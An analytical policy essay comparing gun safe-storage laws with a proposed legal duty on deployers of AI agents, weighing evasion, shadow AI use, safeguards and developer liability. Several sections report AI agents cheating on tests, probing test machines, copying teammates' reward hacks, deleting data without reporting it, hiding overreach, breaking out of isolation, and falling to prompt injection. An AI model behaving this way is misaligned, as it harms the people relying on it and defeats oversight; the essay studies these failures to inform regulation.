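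Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used that staggered adoption to run a difference-in-differences study of identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. A 2008 version of the study, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The result therefore depends on how many years of data the study covers, either because the laws needed time to work or because the effect is too small to detect reliably.

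The 6.1% reflects precautions by victims as well as greater care by companies. People who learn that a thief has their data can freeze their credit, which prevents identity theft even if the company does not improve its security. Notified victims may also be more likely to report a theft, which would hide some of the benefit. A similar rule for agents would presumably work best where a warned victim can still act, for instance by cancelling an order or changing a password.

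Many breach laws excuse companies whose stolen data was encrypted, much as storage laws excuse owners who locked up their guns. In a 2011 study of hospitals, Miller and Tucker found no sign that encryption reduced publicised data losses. Losses through staff fraud and missing computers were more common among hospitals that used it. Staff may have become less careful with equipment they believed was safe, or may have been able to read the data despite the encryption. Exempting deployers that adopted one named safeguard could likewise fail to reduce harm.

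### Are firms easier to reach than households?

A duty is easier to enforce against companies because they have registered addresses, contracts with their software suppliers, and lawyers who read about new laws, and the larger ones can pay damages. They also attract the attention of attorneys general. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it tested powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Both actions concern a developer testing its own models, but they show how quickly officials can act against a well-known company.

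Companies may still not know which agents they are supposed to control. Many gun owners don't know that their state has a storage law, but most know that they own a gun. A company's lawyers may know the law but not that an employee in marketing has connected an agent to the customer database. Blycha and colleagues believe that employees at most organisations now use agents without approval and that directors often don't know. They offer no survey, but the claim is plausible because many agents take minutes to install. A duty might first prompt companies to list their agents, which would be useful in itself.

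Lawyers can also help a company avoid a duty. The employers that decided Local Law 144 didn't apply to them may have had legal advice. A large firm can put a risky agent in a subsidiary with few assets or hire a small contractor to run it. Firms are easier to find than households, but they are better at arguing that a law doesn't cover them, so a precise law matters more for them.

Small firms have most of a household's disadvantages. A five-person business has no compliance department, may never hear of the law and could be bankrupted by one large claim, though its customers can at least find it. It could reasonably rely on its software supplier or insurer to tell it which settings to use. Many small businesses already rely in this way on payment companies, which set security rules for card payments and can fine businesses that break them.

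Individuals are the hardest to reach. Most have few assets, no insurance that would clearly apply and no reason to read about AI law. In one respect they are easier to detect than careless gun owners, because a regulator can scan the internet for exposed agents without entering anyone's home. Researchers found more than 20,000 OpenClaw agents this way, and a regulator could repeat the scan every week. A scan finds an agent's network address but not its owner's name, so the regulator would need the internet provider to identify the owner or at least pass on a warning. A warning might be enough for the many owners who exposed their agents by mistake. It would help less with agents that a scan can't see, or with an agent that breaks into a system to carry out an ordinary request, as one allegedly did to get its owner into the full fitness class.

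## Would the harm move elsewhere?

Some harm would probably move elsewhere if lawmakers put a custodial duty on deployers of AI agents, and probably more than when parents lock up their guns. A suicidal teenager who can't reach a gun often doesn't look for another method, whereas a company has months to plan around a new rule. But switching cancels a law's benefit only if many people do it or if they switch to something much worse.

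### Suicide by other methods

Athey and colleagues found no sign that young people in states with storage laws had switched methods. Schell and colleagues found that gun policies changed total suicides and total homicides in the same direction as gun deaths, and by only slightly less. That result covers all the gun laws they studied, not just child access prevention (CAP) laws.

In the data behind the well-known 13% estimate, adolescent suicides by other methods also fell. MacAllister and colleagues cite an estimate by Schell's team that CAP laws in every state would have prevented 1,075 firearm suicides over six years, along with 805 suicides by other methods. Locking up guns can't directly prevent suicides by other methods, so some other factor was probably lowering every kind of suicide. That factor could also conceal some switching from guns to other methods. If it had lowered all suicides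 by a hypothetical 12%, the observed 8.7% fall in non-firearm suicide would mean that about 4% more young people had died by other methods than expected. So there is no evidence of large-scale switching, but a modest amount is possible.

There are good reasons to expect little of the harm to move elsewhere. Purtle and colleagues note that people who attempt suicide mostly use whatever method is at hand and often act on impulse. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents* (Lindsey, Brooks Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that most do so within an hour of first thinking of it. A locked safe may therefore keep a gun out of reach until the crisis passes.

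Teenagers who switch to another method are usually more likely to survive. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 53% of hangings and under 3% of drug overdoses. Even if every teenager kept from a gun tried hanging instead, about 53 of every 100 would die, rather than about 90. If half of them made no attempt, about 27 would die.

When bridges get barriers, some jumping suicides move to nearby sites. In a meta-analysis that Purtle and colleagues describe, barriers and similar changes cut jumping suicides at the protected sites by 86%, while those at nearby sites rose by 44%. Across the cities, jumping suicides still fell by 28%. The evidence on poisons is less clear than Purtle and colleagues suggest. They interpret a review of 62 evaluations of poison restrictions as showing little substitution. In that review, the median fall in poisoning suicides was 1.18 per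 100,000 people, but the median fall in all suicides was only 0.09, and total suicides rose in many places. Either people switched methods or suicide was increasing for other reasons.

Some Canadian research suggests that some people switched to other methods. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* lists several studies in which gun suicides fell and other suicides rose after national gun laws. One of them, by Cheung and Dewa, found fewer gun suicides and more hangings among 15- to 19-year-olds, with no change in the total. Other studies on the list found that both gun suicides and other suicides fell. Most of the listed studies compared one country before and after a law. Hanging also became more common among American teenagers over much of the same period, even though the United States had no comparable national law.

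Data from Missouri give a rough estimate of how much changes in suicide by other methods offset changes in gun suicide. After the state stopped requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 2007, gun suicides among young adults were 21.8% higher and other suicides 8.1% lower, according to *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*. If guns accounted for half of these suicides beforehand, a little over a third of the additional gun suicides were by people who would otherwise have died by another method. That estimate comes from one state and a law about buying guns, so it is a weak guide to storage laws.

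### Killings and self-defence

Juveniles' non-firearm homicides barely changed under storage laws, which suggests the laws didn't lead them to kill with other weapons. Anderson and colleagues are cautious about this result because, without a gun, some young people may use a knife instead while others avoid the fight, and the two effects could cancel out.

Critics of storage laws make a more serious objection, that locking up guns leads to deaths by hindering self-defence. Lott and Whitley (2001), in *Safe-Storage Gun Laws*, found no fall in juvenile accidents or suicides and concluded that the laws increased crime against law-abiding citizens. They argued that the households most prone to accidents are the most likely to ignore the law, so it mainly disarms careful owners whose guns posed little danger. A working-paper version, *Safe Storage Gun Laws*, estimates the yearly increase across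 the 15 states with such laws at more than 300 murders, 3,860 rapes, 24,650 robberies and 25,000 aggravated assaults, at a cost to victims of over $2.6 billion.

The robbery figure is hard to believe. Americans reported about 580,000 robberies to the police in 1995, and around a tenth of robberies happened in people's homes. An extra 24,650 robberies in just 15 states would equal about 40% of all home robberies in the country. The laws could have caused that many only if they also emboldened street robbers, who have little reason to care whether a victim's gun is locked up at home. The surveys also suggest that few owners changed how they stored their guns.

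The doubts about Lott's models mentioned earlier come from Pepper's (2005) review of *The Bias Against Guns*. That book extended the analysis in the 2001 article to a slightly longer period and one more state, so the review is good reason to distrust both works, though it doesn't strictly refute the article.

Anderson and colleagues add that gun killings by adults should have risen if slower access to guns were causing deaths, but they found no rise. They didn't test for changes in robbery or burglary. They also note that owners can buy a quick-access safe that opens with a thumbprint, typically for $150 to $300 in 2018. For most owners, then, complying probably means buying a safe and taking a few more seconds to reach the gun.

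### Staff using unapproved agents

The cheapest way for a company to meet a custodial duty might be to ban agents, but employees would then use them anyway. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office workers said they had used AI tools for work despite believing they were not permitted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a larger global survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% admitted breaking their employer's AI policy and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

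Most of these people were probably using chatbots. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents, but that number comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, who were presumably guessing what other people did. Microsoft, like PagerDuty, sells products that companies might buy in response.

People often evade the rules because the approved tools aren't good enough. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, many because their employer supplied no tools or training, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Bans are especially hard on some people. *"Game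 Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some whose companies disallowed AI used it secretly, and three used it on personal laptops. They feared being slower than their colleagues without it.

An unapproved agent is likely to be more dangerous than an approved one, because the company can't restrict, log or back up something it doesn't know about. IBM found in 2025 that data breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. Organisations with poor security probably have both more unapproved AI use and costlier breaches, so unapproved AI may not cause the whole difference.

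All of this happens without a custodial duty, so it shows that workers are willing to evade restrictions but not how many more would do so under a new law. An episode in Italy gives some idea of how fast people react. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with others in Europe after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023, following an order from the privacy regulator. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. A duty to supervise agents is much milder than a ban, so it should provoke less evasion, but workers could respond similarly if their employer banned agents.

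The wording of the duty would also matter, because if the law excused any company with a written ban, a company could ban agents on paper while its managers ignored their use. This already happens informally. In the survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of the employees who used unapproved AI said their direct managers knew. A company that remained liable for its employees' agents would have a reason to look for those agents or to supply better ones.

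### Open-weight models and foreign servers

Individuals could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The duty would still apply to them, but no outside company would hold records identifying the owner, and no developer could add an automated check later, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, according to *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But those models ran on rented servers, whose operators can keep records. Nobody seems to know how many agents run entirely on their owners' machines.

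Moving to open-weight models would raise the harm from each agent that moved, but probably wouldn't raise total harm by much. People choose these models mostly for price, privacy or control, and a hobbyist who has never heard of a custodial duty has no reason to switch because of it. Someone who does switch to avoid the law probably intends to misuse the agent.

A company could also move its agents abroad, by running them on foreign servers or hiring a foreign contractor. Moving the servers should do little to avoid liability if the law applies based on where the victims are. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers deployers outside the EU when their systems' output is used inside it. Hiring a contractor would protect the company better, especially if the contractor has few assets in the victims' country. The harm would be about the same, but victims would find it harder to collect compensation.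 No study seems to have measured whether deployers of agents have relocated to avoid regulation.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best-measured comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Like a custodial duty, it required companies to take care with something they already used, and it applied to EU residents' data across borders. Companies responded mainly by reducing their activity.

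In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of the market, they calculated that app use and the benefit to consumers would both be about a third lower in the long run. This long-run estimate is less certain because it depends on guessing how popular apps that were never made would have become. Some of the apps that left were presumably abandoned projects that few people would miss.

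Companies that stayed used less data. Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that, after the law, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable US firms. They estimated that the law raised the cost of data by 20% on average.

Some activity moved to larger suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that in the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers when serving EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, such as Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, the overall drop had disappeared, which suggests that some websites had waited to see whether anyone would enforce the law.

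If a custodial duty for agents had effects similar to those of the privacy law, which is an inference, many small deployers would stop using agents and others would move to a few large developers' products. Moving to those products could reduce harm if they had safer default settings, though it would also make more deployers depend on the same defaults. None of the three studies measured harm to privacy, so they show the law's drawbacks but not how much good it did.

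### Approval without checking

A company could also comply by paying someone to approve whatever the agent proposes. This is probably the most tempting option, because it keeps the agent fast and leaves a record that looks like supervision. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all of its requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent submits 200 approval requests a day and a reviewer earns $50 an hour. Spending a minute on each request would cost about $167 a day, while approving each with a two-second click would cost less than $6. After an accident, the company could produce the same log of 200 approvals in either case.

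Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on 300,000 denials of software-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. The software was much simpler than an AI agent, but the doctors were in a similar position to an employee who approves an agent's actions in bulk.

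Approving an agent's actions without checking them leaves the risk about the same, and it can increase total harm if it replaces a safeguard that works. A firm that would otherwise have removed the agent's ability to delete records may decide that a signature is enough. Ben Green, who examined 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the job those policies give them, and that the policies make flawed software look acceptable. The agent's operator may also blame the employee who clicked "approve", much as employers in New York avoided the hiring law by saying that a recruiter made the decision.

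Colorado's new law does not count a review in which the reviewer simply accepts the software's answer. That helps in principle, but an investigator would have to show that the reviewer hadn't really checked the answer. The time between request and approval would often be good evidence, if the deployer recorded it.

### Giving up useful agents

Some deployers would stop using agents and give the work back to people. This already happens without any law. WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt new technology, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries and found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributes the trend to workers' fear that AI would replace them. The survey shows that falling back on manual work is common, but it doesn't show how many companies would do so because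 of a custodial duty.

Whether this reduces harm depends on how often people make the same mistakes, and they make many. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the company's live database while trying to fix a problem late at night. The backups had been failing unnoticed, and the company lost about six hours of data, affecting around 5,000 projects. The accident was much like the one at PocketOS, except that a tired person made the mistake instead of an agent. In 2022 the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, reported that nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years.

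Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often agents and people destroy data when doing the same work. The table uses invented rates to show why the comparison matters. It shows the number of serious accidents a year if there are 10,000 maintenance jobs a year.

| Who does the work | Accidents a year | Change if people take over |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without safeguards | 4 | 2 fewer |
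| Agent with safeguards | 1 | 1 more |
| People | 2 | n/a |

With these numbers, a duty does good if it scares off careless deployers and harm if it scares off careful ones. The careful ones may be more likely to leave, because their lawyers read new laws and warn them about the penalties. Lott and Whitley's argument that gun storage laws mostly change the behaviour of people who were never dangerous fits AI deployers better than gun owners. A gun owner who locks up a pistol can still use it after a few seconds, but a company that abandons a well-guarded agent loses all of its benefits.

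Some work would stop. For example, an agent may check every invoice for errors at a company that could only afford to have an employee check one in ten. Without the agent, most of the errors would go through. Nobody would connect that harm to the law, so studies of agent accidents would miss it.

### Planning around a rule

Companies would probably find ways around a duty more often than teenagers in crisis find other methods of suicide, although this too is an inference. A teenager in crisis has perhaps an hour, acts alone and uses what is within reach. A company can take legal advice, compare suppliers and write a policy that satisfies the statute at the lowest cost. Its reason for using an agent also doesn't pass the way a suicidal crisis does.

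But deployers can evade a rule only if they know about it and have thought about the risk, and most of the accidents described so far came from people who hadn't thought about the risk. PocketOS had left its backups on the same volume as its data, and a company that hasn't noticed a flaw like that won't look for a way around a rule against it. The danger is that such deployers will ignore the law, and the harm will continue as before.

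A duty would backfire if evasion added more harm than compliance removed. Suppose each deployer who complies halves the harm from its agents, and each one who evades the law moves to a route twice as harmful. The law would then backfire only if more than a third of those who responded to it chose evasion, because one evader adds as much harm as two compliers remove. If the other route were only 20% more harmful, it would take more than five evaders for every two compliers. Approval without checking is probably closer to the second case, since it mostly continues what deployers already do, while a secret agent on an employee's laptop could be closer to the first.

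## Can deployers prevent the harm, or is it up to developers?

Deployers can prevent a good deal of the harm from AI agents, mainly by limiting what an agent can do. They have much less control over how it behaves within those limits, because that depends on how the developer trained it. Developers also choose the default settings, which many deployers never change. A duty on deployers alone would therefore miss part of the problem. There is also more evidence that safeguards work for guns than for agents, because researchers have compared guns that hurt children with guns that didn't.

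### How well do locks work?

The main study of gun storage is *Gun storage practices and risk of youth suicide and unintentional firearm injuries* (Grossman and colleagues, 2005). This case-control study compared the storage of 106 guns with which someone under 20 had attempted suicide or caused an accidental injury to that of 480 guns from other households in the same areas.

Locked guns had a 73% lower risk of being involved in one of these shootings, and unloaded guns a 70% lower risk, according to the University of Washington's *Safe storage of guns does make difference study finds* (2005). Locking up the ammunition was associated with a 61% reduction, and storing it separately with a 55% reduction. Everytown, citing the same study, reports that households that locked up both guns and ammunition had a 78% lower risk of self-inflicted injury than those that locked up neither.

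A law that persuaded careless owners to buy locks would probably achieve less than the study's estimate implies. Parents who lock up their guns may also watch their children more closely or get help sooner for a depressed teenager, and the estimate would include some of the benefit of that care. A shooting may also change how people remember storing their guns.

*Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* partly addresses this problem by comparing only people who died by suicide, so everyone in the comparison was at high risk. Among those aged 15 to 20, 26 of the 43 who used a gun had lived in a home with an unlocked gun, compared with none of the seven who used another method. If storage were unrelated to method, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in 300 samples of this size, though seven deaths are very few to rely on. The other 17 who used a gun, about 40%, had lived in homes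 where every gun was locked. Some may have found a gun elsewhere, but others presumably had the key or knew the code, as many teenagers in the surveys said they did.

### What stops an agent?

No comparable study of agent accidents seems to exist. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers run agents with and without a safeguard.

Limiting agents' permissions greatly reduced successful attacks in these tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) gave agents office tasks such as answering email, with malicious instructions hidden in the material they had to read. These attacks, called prompt injections, succeeded about half the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate fell to about 7% when the agent had to pick the tools it needed before reading anything and lost access to the rest. This method couldn't help in the 17% of test cases where the tools needed for the task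 were also enough for the attack. GPT-4o is old now and newer models resist these attacks better, but removing a tool blocks attacks that need it, whatever the model.

Many deployers rely on telling the agent what not to do. Kouremetis (2026) tested how well this works in *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode. He gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, each with a hidden answer to find, and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The models cheated 33.0% of the time when the prompt did not forbid it, and 8.5% of the time when it listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

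That is a large improvement for one paragraph of text, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models seemed to cheat more with the instructions, though this may be chance, since each model tried each exercise only once under each prompt. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have ended the web searches whether or not the models obeyed instructions, but it wouldn't have stopped the probing.

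Most of the evidence on isolation comes from its failures, such as Anthropic's four break-ins. These few cases suggest what isolation would have prevented, but not how often it works.

Unlike gun locks, approval prompts get weaker with use. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command, and older research on attention suggests why. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening baggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a three-week field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), people heeded security warnings on their phones less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

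A second AI system can review requests without getting bored, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a weakness in this approach when agents work in teams. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, teammates shared a record of each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, because the rejected work stayed where other agents could copy it. A deployer could presumably fix this by hiding rejected work from the rest of the team, but few people would think of that without having read the study.

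### Choosing the model is a safeguard

Deployers can't retrain a model, but they can usually pick a different one, and test results from the security company Gray Swan show how much this choice can matter. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

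| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that moved from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon would cut cheating by 87% on this test without changing supplier. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's experiment cut it by 74%. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but choosing a better model seems to reduce cheating at least as much as giving strict instructions.

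The differences between the best models are less certain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may be no better than Gemini 4 Neon. Other tests also show a narrower spread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks and found cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. AISI considers these rates minimums because its detection software can miss some cheating. The choice of model probably matters most for deployers who would otherwise use a cheap or outdated one.

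No model is best at everything, either. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, although they cheated more often than OpenAI's. The prompt injection result may matter more to a deployer whose agent reads email from strangers. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Courts could use the existing doctrine of negligent entrustment to treat the choice of model as a question of care. Under that doctrine, someone who lends a car to a person they know is a dangerous driver can be liable for the crash. A deployer that gave customer records to a model with a published cheating rate above 50% might face a similar argument. The argument would be weaker against a small business that bought a finished product and never learned which model it used.

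### How agents differ from guns

Unlike a gun, an AI agent can act against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes 44 cases in which agents clearly did so. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something to hide it. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 complaints from public posts. Of these, 17.2% describe destructive actions and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about agents that behave well, so the reports can't show how common such behaviour is.

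This difference makes half-measures less effective for agents than for guns. A teenager may find a key, but an agent can try many routes in a few minutes, and if one is blocked it may try another. However, the difference also makes strong measures more effective, because a deployer can remove the dangerous power altogether, rehearse the task on a copy of the data and record every step, which no parent can do with a child. So the expected effect of a duty depends a good deal on whether it requires limits the agent can't get around.

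A gun lock is also a settled standard, so an owner can buy one and forget about it. Agent safeguards change within months. Claude Code's default went from manual approval to an automated check in 2026, and the share of runs in which Anthropic's models cheated fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. This lowers the expected effect of a duty, since deployers will be slow to follow such changes and a statute will be slower.

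The third difference is that a parent can see whether a gun is loaded, but a deployer can't inspect a model to see what it will do. Asking the model doesn't help much, since Constantin reports that most of the five models AISI tested didn't admit to cheating. This also lowers the expected effect, at least for any duty to make sure that an agent is safe. It matters less for permissions, which a deployer can read in a settings file. Inspection is also less reliable for guns than it sounds, because parents often misjudge whether their teenagers can open the safe.

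A developer can overnight update thousands of agents that are already in use, whereas a gun maker can't add a lock to a pistol it sold ten years ago. A duty on developers could therefore take effect faster than any storage law has.

### A standard of care that moves

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for coal barges that sank in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI agents, deployers couldn't defend themselves by showing that everyone else also let agents run unsupervised.

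The drawback of this flexibility is that a deployer can fall below the standard without changing anything. A firm that sets up an agent carefully in March may be negligent by October if a much better safeguard has appeared and the firm hasn't noticed. A company with a security team can keep up with new safeguards, but a dentist who uses an agent to book appointments probably can't.

A custodial statute could list the safeguards, which would help the dentist, but the list would go out of date. A rule requiring manual approval of every action would have done so within months. Lawmakers could instead let a regulator revise the list every year or so and treat anyone following the current version as careful. This would be the closest equivalent to the locked-container exemption in gun laws. The regulator would need enough staff, though, and Colorado's budget for its new law covers less than half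 an employee, which is a discouraging sign.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI agents, whether that is the deployer or the developer depends on the safeguard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could spend $2 million to make its agent ask before deleting a database, and that 100,000 deployers use the product. If each deployer had to add the same step itself, at three hours of work and $50 an hour, the total would be $15 million, and many would never do it. The developer can clearly add this safeguard more cheaply. But a deployer can decide in a minute whether its billing agent ever needs to delete anything, while the developer would have to ask all 100,000 customers.

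Training is the clearest case of prevention that is up to developers, since nobody else can do it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models, then used those attacks in training GPT-5.6. This substantially reduced the success of prompt injection against GPT-5.6, and every deployer that used the model benefited without doing anything.

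Legal scholars divide responsibility between deployers and developers in different ways. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, but would extend their duty to cover economic and emotional injuries, as well as physical ones, when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a victim could take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something like a crime or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could expect.

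Under these rules, the man who allegedly lost his fitness class to someone else's agent could sue the developer even though he lost only a booking. He wouldn't have to find out what went wrong in training. Ramakrishnan's doctrine applies to developers, so ordinary negligence law would still apply to the agent's owner for giving it the task.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability may discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models, because doing so creates evidence that victims can use in lawsuits. He therefore wants regulation before release, with government bodies or credible outside experts checking that developers investigate properly. Deployers have the same reason not to test their agents too closely.

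Herbosch argues that liability should follow each party's degree of control over the AI system. He would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American courts hold makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that left the factory cracked, but usually judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed. Under his classification, developers would have to pay for some failures however careful they had been. Courts would still need a way to tell whether bad data caused a particular deletion.

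Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, aimed mostly at developers. To meet it, an agent has to describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it, show how certain it is when it gives advice, check periodically that it is still doing what the user wanted, and keep tamper-evident records. A court would ask whether the agent had these features, which a jury can judge without understanding machine learning. If the records were missing, the court could hold that against whoever controlled them.

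Yao's confirmation rule resembles the approval step that people already click through, but it would cover far fewer actions. It would apply only to acts that are irreversible, affect third parties, cost significant money or have legal consequences. Only about one in 125 of the actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, and people may well read such rare requests, as Claude Code users seem to do with plans. The other categories would add more requests, and how many would depend on how broadly a court read "affecting third parties".

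Yao argues that a user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode after a clear warning takes on a larger share of the blame, but that the developer stays responsible for some acts. Permission to "send replies autonomously" wouldn't excuse a design that let the agent invent accusations about a stranger and publish them. For the Davos sponsorship, Yao would first blame whoever let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap, and would blame Heyneman only if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make deals.

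### What Britain did with self-driving cars

Britain has already moved responsibility from the user of an autonomous machine to its maker. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself, including for speeding. Before the government authorises a car, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has to take responsibility for how it drives. A regulator can then fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

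The person in the seat must still take over when the car signals them to, and they remain responsible for things such as insurance and seat belts. A licensed operator must oversee journeys in cars where nobody can take over, such as driverless taxis. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

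An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim of a self-driving crash first, then lets it reclaim the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault. The insurer can refuse the owner's own claim, or recover money from them, if the owner failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. This is a small custodial duty that owners can easily meet.

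The comparison with cars supports making developers responsible for how an agent behaves, but general-purpose agents are harder to authorise than cars. A regulator can test a car on the kinds of roads it will drive on. A general-purpose agent can write software and negotiate a sponsorship, and its developer can't know in advance which databases a customer will connect to it. The case for moving responsibility to the developer is therefore strongest for agents sold to do one job, such as booking appointments, and weakest for a coding agent that a company connects to its live systems.

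### Safe defaults and shared duties

Medicine bottles offer a longer record of safe defaults. Since the early 1970s, US law has required child-resistant caps on many medicines, which put a safeguard into homes where parents had never thought about poisoning. Rodgers (1996) estimated that the caps reduced children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%. Viscusi (1984) found no clear benefit from the caps on aspirin and suggested that parents had felt safe enough to leave medicine within reach, or had left awkward caps off. The two studies covered different drugs and periods. Parents probably did become somewhat more careless, but the fall in deaths is hard to explain if this cancelled the caps' effect entirely.

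A possible inference from pill bottles is that developers should ship agents with narrow permissions and that deployers should still be responsible for how they use them. If developers paid for every accident, deployers would have little reason to restrict their agents or keep backups, but if deployers paid instead, developers would improve the default settings only as far as customers noticed and cared. A shared duty could make the developer responsible for the default settings and the deployer responsible for any settings it loosens, the task it chooses and the data it connects. The dentist could then comply by keeping the default settings.

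Open-weight models fit this arrangement badly because someone who downloads one and builds an agent around it chooses every setting and is both developer and deployer. Companies that build agents on another company's model, as Cursor did in the PocketOS case, would also need to share the duty.

Developers could also exploit the rule by shipping settings so restrictive that almost everyone turns them off, which would leave deployers legally at fault for accidents. Many Claude Code users already turn off its permission checks, though nothing suggests that Anthropic designed them to be ignored. A court or regulator would have to judge a default setting by how many people keep it, and only the developer has that number.

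## How large an effect is plausible, and what would increase it?

A custodial duty for AI agents might prevent about 1% of the harm that agents cause if few deployers have heard of the law, and about 8% if the law is widely publicized and actively enforced. Both estimates come from multiplying assumptions, so they aren't forecasts, but they give a sense of scale and show which parts of a law matter most.

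### A formula and a check on guns

Five shares, multiplied together, describe the chain from a statute to less harm:

harm reduced = covered × aware × adopting × stopped × not displaced

"Covered" is the share of agent harm that comes from deployers under the law. "Aware" is the share of those deployers who know about it. "Adopting" is the share of aware deployers who add safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, so it reflects whether they expect a penalty. "Stopped" is the share of harm that the new safeguards prevent, and "not displaced" is the share of prevented harm that doesn't reappear elsewhere. Strictly, each share should weight deployers by the harm they are likely to cause, so that a company with a million customer records counts for more than a hobbyist.

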